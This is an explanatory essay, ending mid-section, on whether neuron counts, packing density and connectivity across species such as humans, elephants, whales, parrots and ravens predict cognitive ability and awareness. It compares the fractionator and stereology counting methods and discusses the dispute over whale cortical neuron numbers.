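# Do neuron number, density and connectivity predict intelligence and awareness?

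## The question and the terms it needs

For well over a century, biologists have searched the brains of different species for a feature that explains why some animals learn and reason better than others. Most current work looks at the number of neurons (nerve cells) in a brain, their density (how many there are in each gram or cubic millimetre of tissue), and connectivity (how neurons or whole regions link up). Awareness is a separate question, because even a measure that predicted problem solving perfectly might not show how much an animal feels, or whether it feels anything.

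Brain size alone does not settle the first question. Sperm whale and killer whale brains weigh eight to nine kilograms and elephant brains up to five, against about 1.4 for a person, according to Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind*. Horses and cows also have large brains, but they seem less intelligent than parrots and ravens. A raven's brain is only about the size of a walnut, yet Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, found that these three members of the crow family do as well as great apes at resisting a misguided reach for food.

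### Neurons and the parts of the brain

A neuron collects signals from other cells and fires an electrical pulse if the combined signal is strong enough. The signals arrive mostly at its dendrites, which are short, branching fibres. The pulse leaves along the axon, a single fibre that may end a fraction of a millimetre away or, in a large animal, metres away. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another, usually by releasing a chemical. A neuron in the human cortex has thousands of synapses, so two brains with the same number of neurons can be wired very differently. "Connectivity" can refer to synapses seen under a microscope, bundles of axons between regions, or regions whose activity rises and falls together in a scanner, and these measures may disagree.

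The cortex is the folded outer layer of the mammalian forebrain. It belongs to the pallium, a part of the forebrain that all vertebrates have. Birds have a pallium but no layered cortex. The *NSF Workshop Report* on intelligent behaviour in animals describes their pallial neurons as sitting in dense clusters. Associative areas are the parts of the pallium that combine information and are not mainly sensory or motor. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is the best-known one in mammals. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a region at the back of the bird pallium with a similar function.

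The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, takes up about a tenth of the human brain's volume but holds about four fifths of its neurons. Most of these are tiny granule cells with around four dendrites each. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (Magielse, Heuer and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence that the cerebellum contributes to working memory, decisions and social understanding, as well as to coordinating movement, the role anatomists long assigned it. This evidence makes it hard to justify leaving the cerebellum out of a neuron count, but including it also causes problems, as the elephant will show.

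### From brain mass to neuron counts

Brain mass is the oldest measure, and the usual objection is that it ranks whales and cows too high. Dividing by body mass is meant to correct for this, since a larger body has more muscle to control and more skin to sense. *Assessing Relevance of External Cognitive Measures* gives a brain-to-body ratio of 1.86% for men, 1.25% for bottlenose dolphins and 0.4% for chimpanzees, but the shrew's ratio is 10%. The ratio favours small animals because, across mammals, brain mass grows roughly as body mass to the power of two thirds. An animal a thousand times heavier than another therefore has a brain only about a hundred times heavier, and its ratio is ten times lower.

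Harry Jerison's encephalization quotient (EQ), which dates from the late 1960s, corrects for this. It compares an animal's brain with the brain expected for a mammal of its body mass (both in grams):

EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

For a person of 65 kilograms, 65,000 to the power of two thirds is about 1,617, so the expected brain weighs 194 grams. An actual brain of 1,350 grams gives a quotient of 7.0. A five-tonne elephant with a 4.6-kilogram brain has a quotient of 1.3. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) point out in *The elephant brain in numbers* that this is about the value for a walrus, a camel or a squirrel. It fits badly with an animal that cooperates and can recognise itself in a mirror.

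The best-known counterexample is that capuchins, small monkeys of Central and South America, have higher quotients than gorillas, although gorillas have greater cognitive ability. In round figures, a 3-kilogram capuchin with a 70-gram brain scores 2.8, and a 120-kilogram gorilla with a 500-gram brain scores 1.7. But the gorilla's brain exceeds its expected mass by about 208 grams, and the capuchin's by only 45. The same quotient represents much more brain tissue beyond the expected amount in a big brain than in a small one. Subtracting the expected mass instead of dividing by it doesn't solve the problem, because the person and the elephant above then come out almost level, with surpluses of 1.2 and 1.1 kilograms.

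The quotient can also change while the brain stays the same. If the 65-kilogram person gains 25 kilograms, the quotient drops from 7.0 to 5.6. Something similar may happen over evolutionary time. *Why big brains?* cites evidence that changes in brain size lag behind changes in body size in carnivores, so a high quotient may result from a recent decrease in body size. The formula also holds only for mammals; for an ant weighing four milligrams, it predicts a brain weighing three milligrams.

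EQ always appealed partly because it ranked humans first by a wide margin. This is a poor reason to trust it, since we learn little from a ranking if we chose the measure for who came first. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues compared measures across non-human primates and found that plain brain size predicted cognitive ability better than EQ did, a result that *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* calls counterintuitive. In 2021 *A Farewell to the Encephalization Quotient*, by van Schaik, Triki and colleagues, proposed a replacement for use among primates.

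Absolute brain size is also an unreliable proxy for processing capacity, because brains of equal mass can hold different numbers of neurons. In primates, brain mass rises almost in proportion to neuron number. In rodents it rises much faster, so a large rodent brain holds fewer neurons than a primate brain of the same mass. Olkowicz and colleagues, in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), found that parrot and songbird brains contain on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of equal mass, which makes the raven's intelligence much less surprising given its small brain.

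Roth and Dicke's *Evolution of the brain and intelligence* (2005) had already argued that the number of cortical neurons and the conduction speed of axons together track intelligence better than brain size or encephalization. The elephant was an obvious test of this claim. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved the right half of one adult male's brain, estimated the number of cells by sampling the nuclei, and doubled the result. The table compares the elephant with a human, using the same body masses as above.

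| Measure | Person | African elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 1.35 kg | 4.6 kg |
| Brain as share of body mass | 2.1% | 0.09% |
| Encephalization quotient | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 257 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebellum | about 69 billion | 251 billion |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | 5.6 billion |

The elephant brain has three times as many neurons as the human brain, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, perhaps because controlling a boneless trunk takes many neurons. The human cortex has about three times as many neurons as the elephant cortex. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that cortical neurons are what matters. They had predicted the elephant's low cortical count, which counts in their favour. However, they had earlier proposed that the cortex and cerebellum combined correlate best with cognitive ability, which would put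 the elephant far ahead of us, and they narrowed the hypothesis to the cortex after the neurons were counted.

The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, is an exception even to the narrower version. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* reports that it has twice as many neurons as a person in the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex. Either pilot whales are more intelligent than anyone has noticed, or something besides the number of neurons matters, or the counts are wrong. The last possibility deserves some weight because *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex with averages from 10.2 to 21 billion neurons.

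### What "predicts" can mean

The claim that neuron count predicts intelligence can mean three things. It may be about species, so that in a comparison of the average macaque, raven and dog, the species with more neurons would tend to score higher. It may be about individuals, so that a person with more cortical neurons would tend to outscore a person with fewer. Or it may be causal, so that adding neurons to a brain and changing nothing else would raise its owner's score. Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for another. Magielse and colleagues note that differences within a species may arise through different mechanisms from those that produced the differences between species.

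Supporting a causal claim requires an intervention. In an early experiment from 1993, Britt Anderson tested rats, some of which had been exposed before birth to a chemical that stunts brain growth. The rats' general performance across several tasks correlated with their brain weight. This is stronger evidence of causation than any survey provides, but a chemical that removes neurons may also disrupt the connections between those that remain.

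For the first two kinds of claim the usual statistic is the correlation coefficient, r. It runs from −1, where one quantity falls exactly as the other rises, through 0, where they have no linear relation, to 1, where they rise in perfect step. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in one quantity that the other accounts for. Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?* puts the correlation between brain volume and intelligence in healthy people at 0.3 to 0.4, so brain volume accounts for 9 to 16% of the variance. (Later and larger surveys have come out lower.)

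An r of 0.3 predicts a single person's IQ only weakly. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would therefore score 104.5 on average, but their scores would still have a standard deviation of 14.3, barely less than in the general population. "Accounts for" is also a statistical phrase here and doesn't imply that larger brains cause higher scores. Both might result from, say, good childhood nutrition.

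Correlations across species are often much higher than correlations within a species, for reasons largely unrelated to the strength of any mechanism. Each species is represented by an average, which hides the variation between individuals, and the species span a vast range, from mice to whales. Closely related species also share most of their evolutionary history, so ten monkey species are not ten independent observations.

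### How researchers measure cognitive ability

A widely accepted definition of intelligence in people covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought and quick learning. The neurobiologist Horace Barlow preferred a shorter one, according to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as making a guess that uncovers some new underlying order.

In practice, psychologists give many people a set of different tests. People who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and a technique called factor analysis extracts what the scores have in common. This shared factor is general intelligence, or g. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that g typically explains about 40% of the variance in test performance. Narrower abilities and the quirks of single tests account for the rest.

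Abstract reasoning means finding and applying relations that do not depend on the particular objects shown. The standard test is Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each item is a grid of patterns with one piece missing, and the test-taker works out the rule that determines the missing piece. Scores correlate so highly with g that researchers often use them as a substitute for it. Working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a few seconds, correlates with g at 0.72 on average, so the two share about half of their variance.

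None of this shows that g is a physical feature of the brain. Burkart and colleagues describe one model in which mental abilities start out independent and then strengthen one another during development, producing the shared factor without any single cause. If that model is right, a search for the one brain feature underlying g could fail even if the brain measurements are good.

Experimenters can't explain a matrix puzzle to an animal, so they use tests that rely on food. In the cylinder task, the animal sees a treat inside a transparent tube and has to reach in from an open end instead of bumping into the wall in front of it. In reversal learning, the reward moves from one object to another, and the experimenter counts how many trials the animal needs to switch. The design of such tests can distort the results. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* attributes differences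 in performance on the cylinder task to the size of the apparatus, not the size of the brain. Behaviour that looks clever can also mislead. A digging wasp seems to measure its burrow carefully, but if something interrupts it partway, it has to start the whole sequence again.

It is unclear whether animals have a g of their own. The evidence is fairly solid in mice, where a common factor usually explains 30 to 40% of the variance. The evidence in chimpanzees is mixed. One analysis of 106 animals found two separate factors and no g, while a later study of 99, using a slightly different battery, found g. The first analysis also failed to find g in two-year-old children, so the tests may be the problem. Burkart and colleagues use g for the factor within a species and G for its counterpart across species, which is useful because the two could have different causes.

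### Intelligence and awareness

Awareness, or consciousness, means having subjective experience, such as tasting salt, seeing red or having a toothache. It differs from wakefulness, which is a state of arousal. Dreamers have experiences while asleep, and some people with severe brain damage open their eyes and go through cycles of sleep and waking without showing any sign of experience. Awareness also differs from self-awareness, the capacity to represent oneself as an individual. The usual test for self-awareness in animals is whether they use a mirror to inspect a mark on their own body. Some elephants and magpies have passed. Dogs generally fail, but few people conclude from this that dogs feel nothing.

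Consciousness can mean reflection or self-knowledge, but it can also mean simple feeling, such as the pain of a toothache. Scientific American places both intelligence and consciousness at "the high end of our mental life", which may suit the first sense but does not suit the second.

Performance without experience seems to occur in blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when researchers press them to guess, they can point to a light there or name the direction it is moving far more often than chance would predict. This skill is much narrower than the reasoning needed to solve a matrix puzzle, and some researchers suspect that a faint experience goes unreported. Still, blindsight shows that people can use visual information without reporting an experience of it. Experience without test performance is more familiar.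 A person with advanced dementia may be unable to follow the instructions for any reasoning test, and would score at the bottom of every scale described above, but can still feel pain and needs anaesthetic at the dentist.

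## Counting neurons and measuring how densely they are packed

Researchers estimate the number of neurons in a brain by counting a few hundred or a few thousand cells under a microscope and scaling up by a factor of millions. This is how they arrive at figures such as 86 billion for a person and 257 billion for an elephant. The two main methods mostly agree to within a factor of two in people and monkeys, but they differ by a factor of four or more in whales. As a result, the choice of method can change whether people or dolphins appear to have the most cortical neurons of any animal.

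### Dissolving the brain

Neurons are packed unevenly, so a small piece of brain may not represent the rest. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent got around this by destroying the structure altogether. Their method, the isotropic fractionator, is the one behind the elephant count. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, applied it to a small baleen whale whose brain weighed about twice as much as a person's. They worked as follows:

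1. They cut the right half of the brain into its main parts and divided the cortex into 148 blocks, separating grey matter, which contains most of the cell bodies, from white matter, which is mostly axons.
2. They weighed each block and ground it up in detergent. This breaks cells open but leaves the nuclei whole, and since nearly every brain cell has exactly one nucleus, the number of nuclei gives the number of cells.
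3. They added a dye that makes DNA glow under a fluorescence microscope, recorded the volume of the liquid and shook it to spread the nuclei evenly.
4. They counted the nuclei in four tiny samples (aliquots), each with 60 to 300 nuclei, and multiplied the average concentration by the total volume.
5. They treated another sample with an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells. They looked at 500 or more nuclei and noted what share carried it.
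6. They multiplied the number of cells by this share, added up the blocks and doubled the total to allow for the other half of the brain.

Suppose a block of grey matter weighing 1.7 grams makes 50 millilitres of suspension, and a sample of 100 nanolitres has 150 nuclei in it. That is 1.5 million nuclei per millilitre, or 75 million cells in the block. If 27 nuclei out of 500 carry NeuN, 5.4% of the cells are neurons, so the block has about 4 million neurons and a density of about 2,400 per milligram. (These are realistic values for the whale.)

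The random errors are small. Counts from the four aliquots typically varied by less than 10%, and errors in single blocks tend to cancel when there are many blocks. Systematic errors are more worrying. A misplaced cut assigns neurons to the wrong region, and the NeuN step depends on the antibody labelling all the neurons. Some types of neuron lack the protein, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, but a person has so few of these (about 28 million) that missing them hardly changes the total. If the antibody worked poorly in the cortex of some species, however, the count for every block would be too low, and counting more samples would not reveal the error. The method also destroys the tissue, so nobody can check afterward where the neurons were.

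### Sampling intact tissue

Stereology keeps the tissue whole and samples thin sections of it. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues used it to obtain the pilot whale count in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*. They took one hemisphere from each of ten whales, cut it into slabs a centimetre thick and laid a grid of points over the slabs. The number of points that landed on neocortex gave its volume. Then they took small bars of tissue at regular intervals from a random starting place and cut a section 40 micrometres thick from each bar. Focusing down through the section, they counted the neurons inside small boxes of known volume. They recognised a neuron by its pale surroundings and by the dark spot in the middle of its nucleus. The number of neurons per box gives a density, and the density times the volume gives the total:

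30.9 million neurons per cm³ × 1,209 cm³ ≈ 37 billion neurons

They counted 198 neurons per whale on average, so each one stands for almost 190 million.

*Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) points out that this approach needs no assumptions about the shape, size or orientation of cells. It also preserves the anatomy, and researchers can reuse the same brain for other questions, which matters when human brains are hard to obtain.

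Multiplying density by volume to estimate the total has different errors from the fractionator. It depends on a separate volume measurement, and tissue shrinks during preparation. If a block shrinks by 5% along each side, its neurons end up packed 17% more densely, so multiplying that density by the original volume gives too high a count. Neurons are also packed unevenly across the cortex, so sampling too few places adds noise. A person also has to decide by eye whether each cell is a neuron or a glial cell, which supports neurons, and a small neuron can look much like a large glial cell.

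When researchers apply both methods to similar tissue and take enough samples, the results agree. Ridgway, Brownson and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums*, cite such checks in people and macaques, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues cite one in the visual cortex of a chimpanzee. These are all primates, and neurons make up a fairly high share of their cortical cells. Results from different laboratories agree less closely. For the rhesus macaque, stereologists report 2.8 billion neurons in the neocortex, while researchers using the fractionator report 1.7 billion in the whole cortex.

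### How many neurons a person has

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 paper by Frederico Azevedo and colleagues, who dissolved the brains of four men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71. It replaced an earlier figure of 100 billion, which had spread through the literature without a clear source. By 2024 the paper had more than 3,000 citations, and the mathematician Alain Goriely decided to check what can be concluded from a sample of four brains.

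The paper gives the average (86.1 billion), the standard deviation (8.1 billion) and the range. From these, Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, worked out that the four counts must have been 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. He then calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average in the wider population:

mean ± t × (standard deviation ÷ √n) = 86.1 ± 3.18 × (8.1 ÷ √4) ≈ 86 ± 13

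The multiplier t is 3.18 here, against 1.96 for a very large sample, because four brains give only a rough estimate of how much brains vary. The average could therefore be from about 73 to 99 billion neurons. Even this range assumes that the four men were a random sample from a bell-shaped distribution.

Goriely found only one other fractionator study of whole human brains, in which Roberto Lent's group counted 62.1, 63.3, 67.3, 72.0 and 72.1 billion neurons in five women aged 71 to 84. The average is 67.3 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The woman with the most neurons had fewer than the man with the fewest, although both groups were cognitively healthy and both laboratories followed the same procedure.

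There is no good explanation for the gap. The men's brains were heavier, averaging 1,509 grams against 1,291, and scaling the women's average neuron count up in proportion would raise it to about 79 billion. The five women's brains don't support that correction, since the lightest (1,014 grams) had 72.0 billion neurons and the heaviest (1,403 grams) had 63.3 billion, but five brains are too few to rule out a link with weight. The women were also older, though healthy people seem to lose few cortical neurons with age. Small differences in dissection or staining between the laboratories could be responsible too.

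In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, Lent (2025) replies to Goriely in *Brain*. He defends the estimate and recommends using neuron numbers cautiously. He stresses that human brains are difficult to work with after death, and that it is important to have a marker that is specific to neurons and present in all of them. The practical difficulties explain why the sample was so small, but they do not narrow the interval.

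Other counts add to the uncertainty. The 2009 study found an average of 16.3 billion neurons in the cortex. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists a 2023 fractionator study of 43 people that found an average of 10.2 billion. Its counts ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, so even the highest was below the average of the smaller 2009 sample. Stereological counts are higher. Walløe and colleagues cite one of 94 Danish brains that averaged about 19 billion neocortical neurons in women and 23 billion in men. They cite another that found 109 billion granule cells in the cerebellums of 19 men, whereas the fractionator had found about 69 billion cerebellar neurons of all kinds. Adding the stereological figures for men gives about 132 billion neurons.

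86 billion neurons is a reasonable middle value for the human brain, but the true average could be 20 billion lower or 40 billion higher. This uncertainty matters less for comparing species if the same counting method has the same bias in all of them. Goriely thinks we can hope that it does, but this needs testing for each group of animals.

### Scaling rules and density

A scaling rule describes how the mass of a brain, or part of one, changes with its number of neurons across a group of species. It is a power law:

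mass = c × (number of neurons)^a

Here c is a constant for the group and a is the exponent. With an exponent of 1, a brain with ten times the neurons would weigh ten times as much, and its density would stay the same. The exponents that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report are higher than that, and they differ between primates and other mammals:

| | Other mammals | Primates |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, whole brain | 1.291 | 1.130 |
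| Mass increase for ten times the neurons | 19.5 times | 13.5 times |
| Density afterwards | 51% of the original | 74% |
| Exponent, cortex | 1.576 | 1.087 |
| Mass increase for ten times the neurons | 38 times | 12 times |
| Density afterwards | 27% of the original | 82% |

Most mammals need much more extra cortical tissue than primates do to add the same number of neurons. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues, 2014) reports that a young giraffe had 1.7 billion neurons in a cortex weighing 390 grams. A rhesus macaque has the same number in 70 grams. A gorilla's cortex weighs about as much as the giraffe's but has an estimated 8.9 billion neurons.

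The difference seems to come from neuron size. Glia and other non-neuronal cells occur at roughly the same density in every mammal examined so far, so if a brain has few neurons per gram, each neuron and its branches must take up more room. Kazu and colleagues infer that neurons in hoofed animals are about ten times larger than those in primates with the same number of neurons. Tight packing shortens the paths between neurons, which may help computation.

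Neuron density varies between regions of the same brain, so any density figure has to be given with its region. The minke whale had 21,000 neurons per milligram in the brain as a whole, but 130,000 in the cerebellum and 1,500 in the cortex, or 2,400 without the white matter. Within the grey matter, the densest block had almost four times as many neurons per milligram as the sparsest. Stereologists also found regional differences in men, with 37 million neurons per cubic centimetre in the frontal lobe and 67 million in the occipital lobe, which is at the back of the head and handles vision.

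The rules are stated more precisely than the data justify. Kazu and colleagues studied one animal from each of five hoofed species, and they left the giraffe out of the main fits because it was a juvenile. The standard error on their whole-brain exponent was 0.215, so a tenfold rise in neurons could easily go with a 12-fold or a 32-fold rise in brain mass. A curve fitted to species from mice to elephants can also look excellent on a logarithmic graph and still miss individual species by a wide margin.

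### Birds, carnivores and the elephant

Birds depart furthest from the mammalian pattern. In 2016, Olkowicz and colleagues used the fractionator to count neurons in 28 bird species, mostly parrots and songbirds. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium, slightly more than a rhesus macaque has in its cortex, although the macaw's brain weighs about 21 grams and the macaque's about 90. A raven's brain weighs 14 grams and has 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium.

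Whole-brain totals understate how unusual this is. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* (Gutiérrez-Ibáñez, Iwaniuk and Wylie, 2018), which uses the same data, reports that the cerebellum holds 40% or less of a parrot's neurons, compared with up to 80% of brain cells in primates. A parrot and a monkey with equal totals would therefore have very different numbers of neurons outside the cerebellum. Most mammals have about four cerebellar neurons for every cortical one, but the ratio varies among groups of birds, so there is no standard way to convert a bird's total into a pallial count.

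In 2022 Kverková and colleagues extended the comparison to around 250 species of reptiles, birds and mammals. Reptiles had far fewer neurons than birds or mammals of similar size. Over more than 300 million years, the relationship between brain size and neuron number changed substantially only four times: in early birds, in early mammals, in the branch of land birds that includes parrots and songbirds, and in monkeys and apes. If this is right, parrots and primates evolved dense forebrains separately.

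Carnivores mostly follow the rule for non-primate mammals. In a 2017 fractionator study, Jardim-Messeder and colleagues found about 530 million cortical neurons in dogs and 250 million in a cat. The raccoon and brown bear are exceptions. The raccoon has a brain about the size of a cat's but twice the expected number of neurons, close to the dog's count. The brown bear has a cortex ten times larger than the cat's but about the same number of neurons, only a quarter of what the rule predicts. The researchers suggested that bears lose neurons because they run short of energy and have to hibernate. This is speculative, and the study included only one or two animals per species, so its bear may have been atypical.

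The African elephant has 5.6 billion cortical neurons, close to the 5.5 billion expected from its brain mass for its branch of mammals. Its cerebellum is very unusual. It contains 45 neurons for every cortical neuron and makes up a quarter of the brain's mass. Only one elephant has been counted, so nobody yet knows how much these figures vary between elephants.

### The whale dispute

Whales have larger brains than people, so a high density of neurons in their cortex would give them the highest cortical counts of any animal. In *Total neocortical cell number in the mysticete brain*, Eriksen and Pakkenberg (2007) used stereology to estimate that minke whales have 12.8 billion neocortical neurons, not far below the human figure. Herculano-Houzel's group doubted this. Whales descend from hoofed mammals, and in November 2014 Kazu and colleagues used the rule for non-primate mammals to predict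 that the short-finned pilot whale would have 3.0 billion cortical neurons. Two weeks later, the same journal published the count of 37.2 billion for the closely related long-finned pilot whale, twelve times the number predicted for the short-finned species.

The 2025 minke whale count was intended to settle the question. Icelandic whalers supplied the animal, and the team put its brain into fixative within an hour of death. Using the fractionator, the team estimated that the cortex had 3.2 billion neurons, a quarter of the stereological figure. The predicted number for a cortex of that mass is 3.4 billion under the rule for non-primate mammals and 35.9 billion under the rule for primates.

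Almost all the whale's other neurons were in the cerebellum, which had 54.2 billion of the brain's 57.5 billion neurons (94%) in 15.5% of the brain's mass. There were 17 cerebellar neurons for every cortical one. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues wonder whether whales need them for low-frequency communication or for the sounds they use in navigation, but they are cautious because echolocating bats have the usual ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons. The minke whale has two thirds as many neurons as a human in its whole brain, but only a fifth as many in its cortex.

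Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute stereology's fourfold higher count of cortical neurons to undersampling. Eriksen and Pakkenberg had examined 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. From a diagram in the 2007 paper, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues estimate that each counting frame contained less than one neuron on average. They add that such sparse sampling does not capture how density varies across the cortex. The fractionator study checked at least 500 nuclei in each of 148 blocks, which together should have included well over a thousand neurons.

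This criticism of the precision is fair, but it doesn't explain why the estimate would be too high. If researchers choose the sites properly, sparse sampling makes an estimate less precise but doesn't bias it upward. With 215 neurons, the random counting error is about 7%. Uneven packing adds to this, but the combined error would be very unlikely to produce a fourfold overestimate.

The pilot whale study, which the critics also suspect of undersampling, gives enough detail for a rough check. Each box was 4,500 square micrometres in area and 20 micrometres deep. At the reported density, a box would hold almost three neurons, so it would take about 70 boxes to find the 198 neurons counted in a typical whale. If the neocortex had only 3 billion neurons, those 70 boxes would contain about 16. Chance might raise that count to 25, but hardly to 198, and certainly not in ten whales in a row. The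 estimates for the ten whales ranged from 29 to 46 billion.

So at least one of the methods probably has a systematic error in whales. The stereologists may have mistaken glia for neurons. To account for the difference, they would have had to misidentify just under one in ten non-neuronal cells in the minke whale and about one in five in the pilot whale. Alternatively, the NeuN antibody may have missed most of the neurons in whale cortex.

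Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that their method must have worked because their count of non-neuronal cells fits both the general mammalian pattern and the earlier stereological figure. This shows that they counted nuclei properly, but it is a weak test of whether they identified the neurons correctly. If the antibody had missed 9.6 billion neurons, they would have been counted among the 133.5 billion non-neuronal cells and inflated that number by only 7 or 8%, too little to notice.

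A better argument is that the antibody clearly worked in the cerebellum, where the count was within the expected range. However, the brainstem and neighbouring structures had less than half the expected number of neurons. The team suggests that whales need fewer neurons there because they have no limbs, but patchy staining would also produce a low count.

The lower minke whale count fits the scaling rule, which also counts in its favour. This isn't decisive, because the brown bear departs from the rule by a factor of four, which is as large as the difference between the two minke whale counts.

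The team counted neurons in half the brain of one male whale and doubled the result, whereas the stereological study used five whales. Their whale may have been unusual, but individual variation probably doesn't explain the discrepancy. In a genetically varied strain of mice, neuron numbers range about 50% either side of the average. Variation on that scale could not produce a fourfold difference, so the single specimen is a smaller problem than the staining.

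Evidence from other whales is mixed. The Copenhagen stereologists reported 15 billion neocortical neurons in the harbour porpoise, whose brain weighs less than a third as much as a human brain. Ridgway and colleagues call a very similar figure for the species "rather extreme" and repeat a suggestion that it came from too little sampling. Yet their own measurements in dolphins are also high. They counted cells in four parts of a killer whale's cortex, found an average of about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre and concluded that killer whales have more cortical neurons than people or pilot whales.

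Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that such averages weight every layer of the cortex equally, although the nearly empty outermost layer is thick. They are right, but correcting for this does not lower the average enough. Even if the outermost layer took up a third of the depth, the average would fall only to about 13,000, whereas the rule for hoofed animals implies fewer than 2,000. A count from the 1950s found 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram in the fin whale, which is between those two figures.

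The fractionator has itself produced a high count in a pilot whale. Darwinian Conservatism's *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage"* (2026), a blog post, cites Avelino-de-Souza's 2018 doctoral thesis, which gives 11.8 billion cortical neurons for the short-finned pilot whale, four times the prediction. Herculano-Houzel told the blogger by email that, as she remembered it, this brain had spent a very long time in fixative and its nuclei glowed without stain, so the team could not be certain which were neurons. This is a good reason to distrust the number, and it shows how much the count depends on staining. Herculano-Houzel added that the group now has a better specimen from a beluga, another toothed whale.

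The stereologists do not seem to have published a reply to the 2025 paper. In 2014, Walløe and colleagues accepted the fractionator as a reliable way to obtain totals, provided the stain identifies the cells correctly.

For the minke whale, 3.2 billion neurons is probably closer to the truth than 12.8 billion, because the lower count came from a fresh, thoroughly sampled specimen, but it could be too low. The figure of 37 billion for the pilot whale now looks doubtful. However, applying the new result to pilot whales assumes that toothed whales follow the same rule as baleen whales, though the two groups separated about 30 million years ago. Nobody has recounted the long-finned pilot whale's neurons. Until somebody does, the pilot whale is weak evidence against the idea that the number of cortical neurons determines intelligence, and the minke whale is weak evidence for it. Avelino-de-Souza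 and colleagues kept the left half of their whale's brain intact, so stereologists may be able to test the new result directly by counting the neurons in its cortex and comparing the total with the count from the dissolved right half.

The table collects the main counts, in billions of neurons. The stereological figures cover only the neocortex.

| Animal | Whole brain | Cortex | Method | Brains |
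|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 86 | 16 | Fractionator | 4 men |
| Person | 67 | – | Fractionator | 5 women |
| Person | – | 10 | Fractionator | 43 |
| Person | – | 21 | Stereology | 94 |
| African elephant | 257 | 5.6 | Fractionator | 1 (half, doubled) |
| Minke whale | 57 | 3.2 | Fractionator | 1 (half, doubled) |
| Minke whale | – | 12.8 | Stereology | 5 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | – | 37 | Stereology | 10 |
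| Giraffe (juvenile) | 11 | 1.7 | Fractionator | 1 (half, doubled) |
| Pig | 2.2 | 0.3 | Fractionator | 1 (half, doubled) |

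## Do species with more neurons do better in cognitive tests?

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the absolute number of neurons in the pallium, uncorrected for body mass, correlates with a species' cognitive ability better than any other feature of the brain. In 2025 Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, including Herculano-Houzel, repeated the claim for vertebrates in general and added that neurons in the associative areas seem to matter most. The minke whale has about a third as many cortical neurons as a gorilla or an orangutan, so they expect its cognitive ability to lie between those of monkeys and great apes, provided that connectivity is similar.

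Species with more neurons could plausibly do better in cognitive tests, since neurons do the brain's processing and more of them could hold and combine more information. The evidence comes from a handful of comparisons across species, most of which began as studies of brain size.

### From brain size to neuron number

In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues found that absolute brain size predicts primates' cognitive scores better than the encephalization quotient does. The scores came from an earlier meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on 24 primate genera. The tasks included reversal learning, picking the odd one out and remembering the location of food for a short time. No laboratory had tested every genus on every task, so the meta-analysis used a statistical model to estimate a general score for each genus from its rank in the experiments that included it. Neocortex size predicted this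 score no better than whole brain size did. Primates with larger brains also tend to have larger bodies, so something else that goes with a large body could explain the link between brain size and scores.

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues ran the same two tests on 567 animals from 36 species, 23 of them primates. In the cylinder task, the animal first learns to take food from an opaque cylinder by reaching in at an open end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent cylinder of the same size, which tempts the animal to reach straight for the food. The animal's score is the share of ten trials in which it gets the food without first touching the outside of the cylinder. In the A-not-B test, the animal finds food under the same cup several times, then watches the experimenter move the food to a different cup. It fails if it goes back to the old cup.

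Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best and explained much more of the variance than brain volume corrected for body mass. However, the Asian elephants had the largest brains in the sample and failed. In *The paradox of the elephant brain* (Nautilus), Herculano-Houzel suggests that elephants may not have enough neurons in the prefrontal cortex for such tasks. This explanation fits her theory, but she proposed it after seeing the result.

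Crows were a bigger exception to the link between brain size and performance. In the 2016 study by Kabadayi and colleagues, ravens did as well on the cylinder task as MacLean's chimpanzees, whose brains have more than 25 times the volume. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, adds that jackdaws outscored capuchins, whose brains are more than 12 times as large. Among the ten bird species with scores, those with larger brains did better. Brain size thus predicted performance within birds and within primates, but it was a very poor guide when comparing birds with primates.

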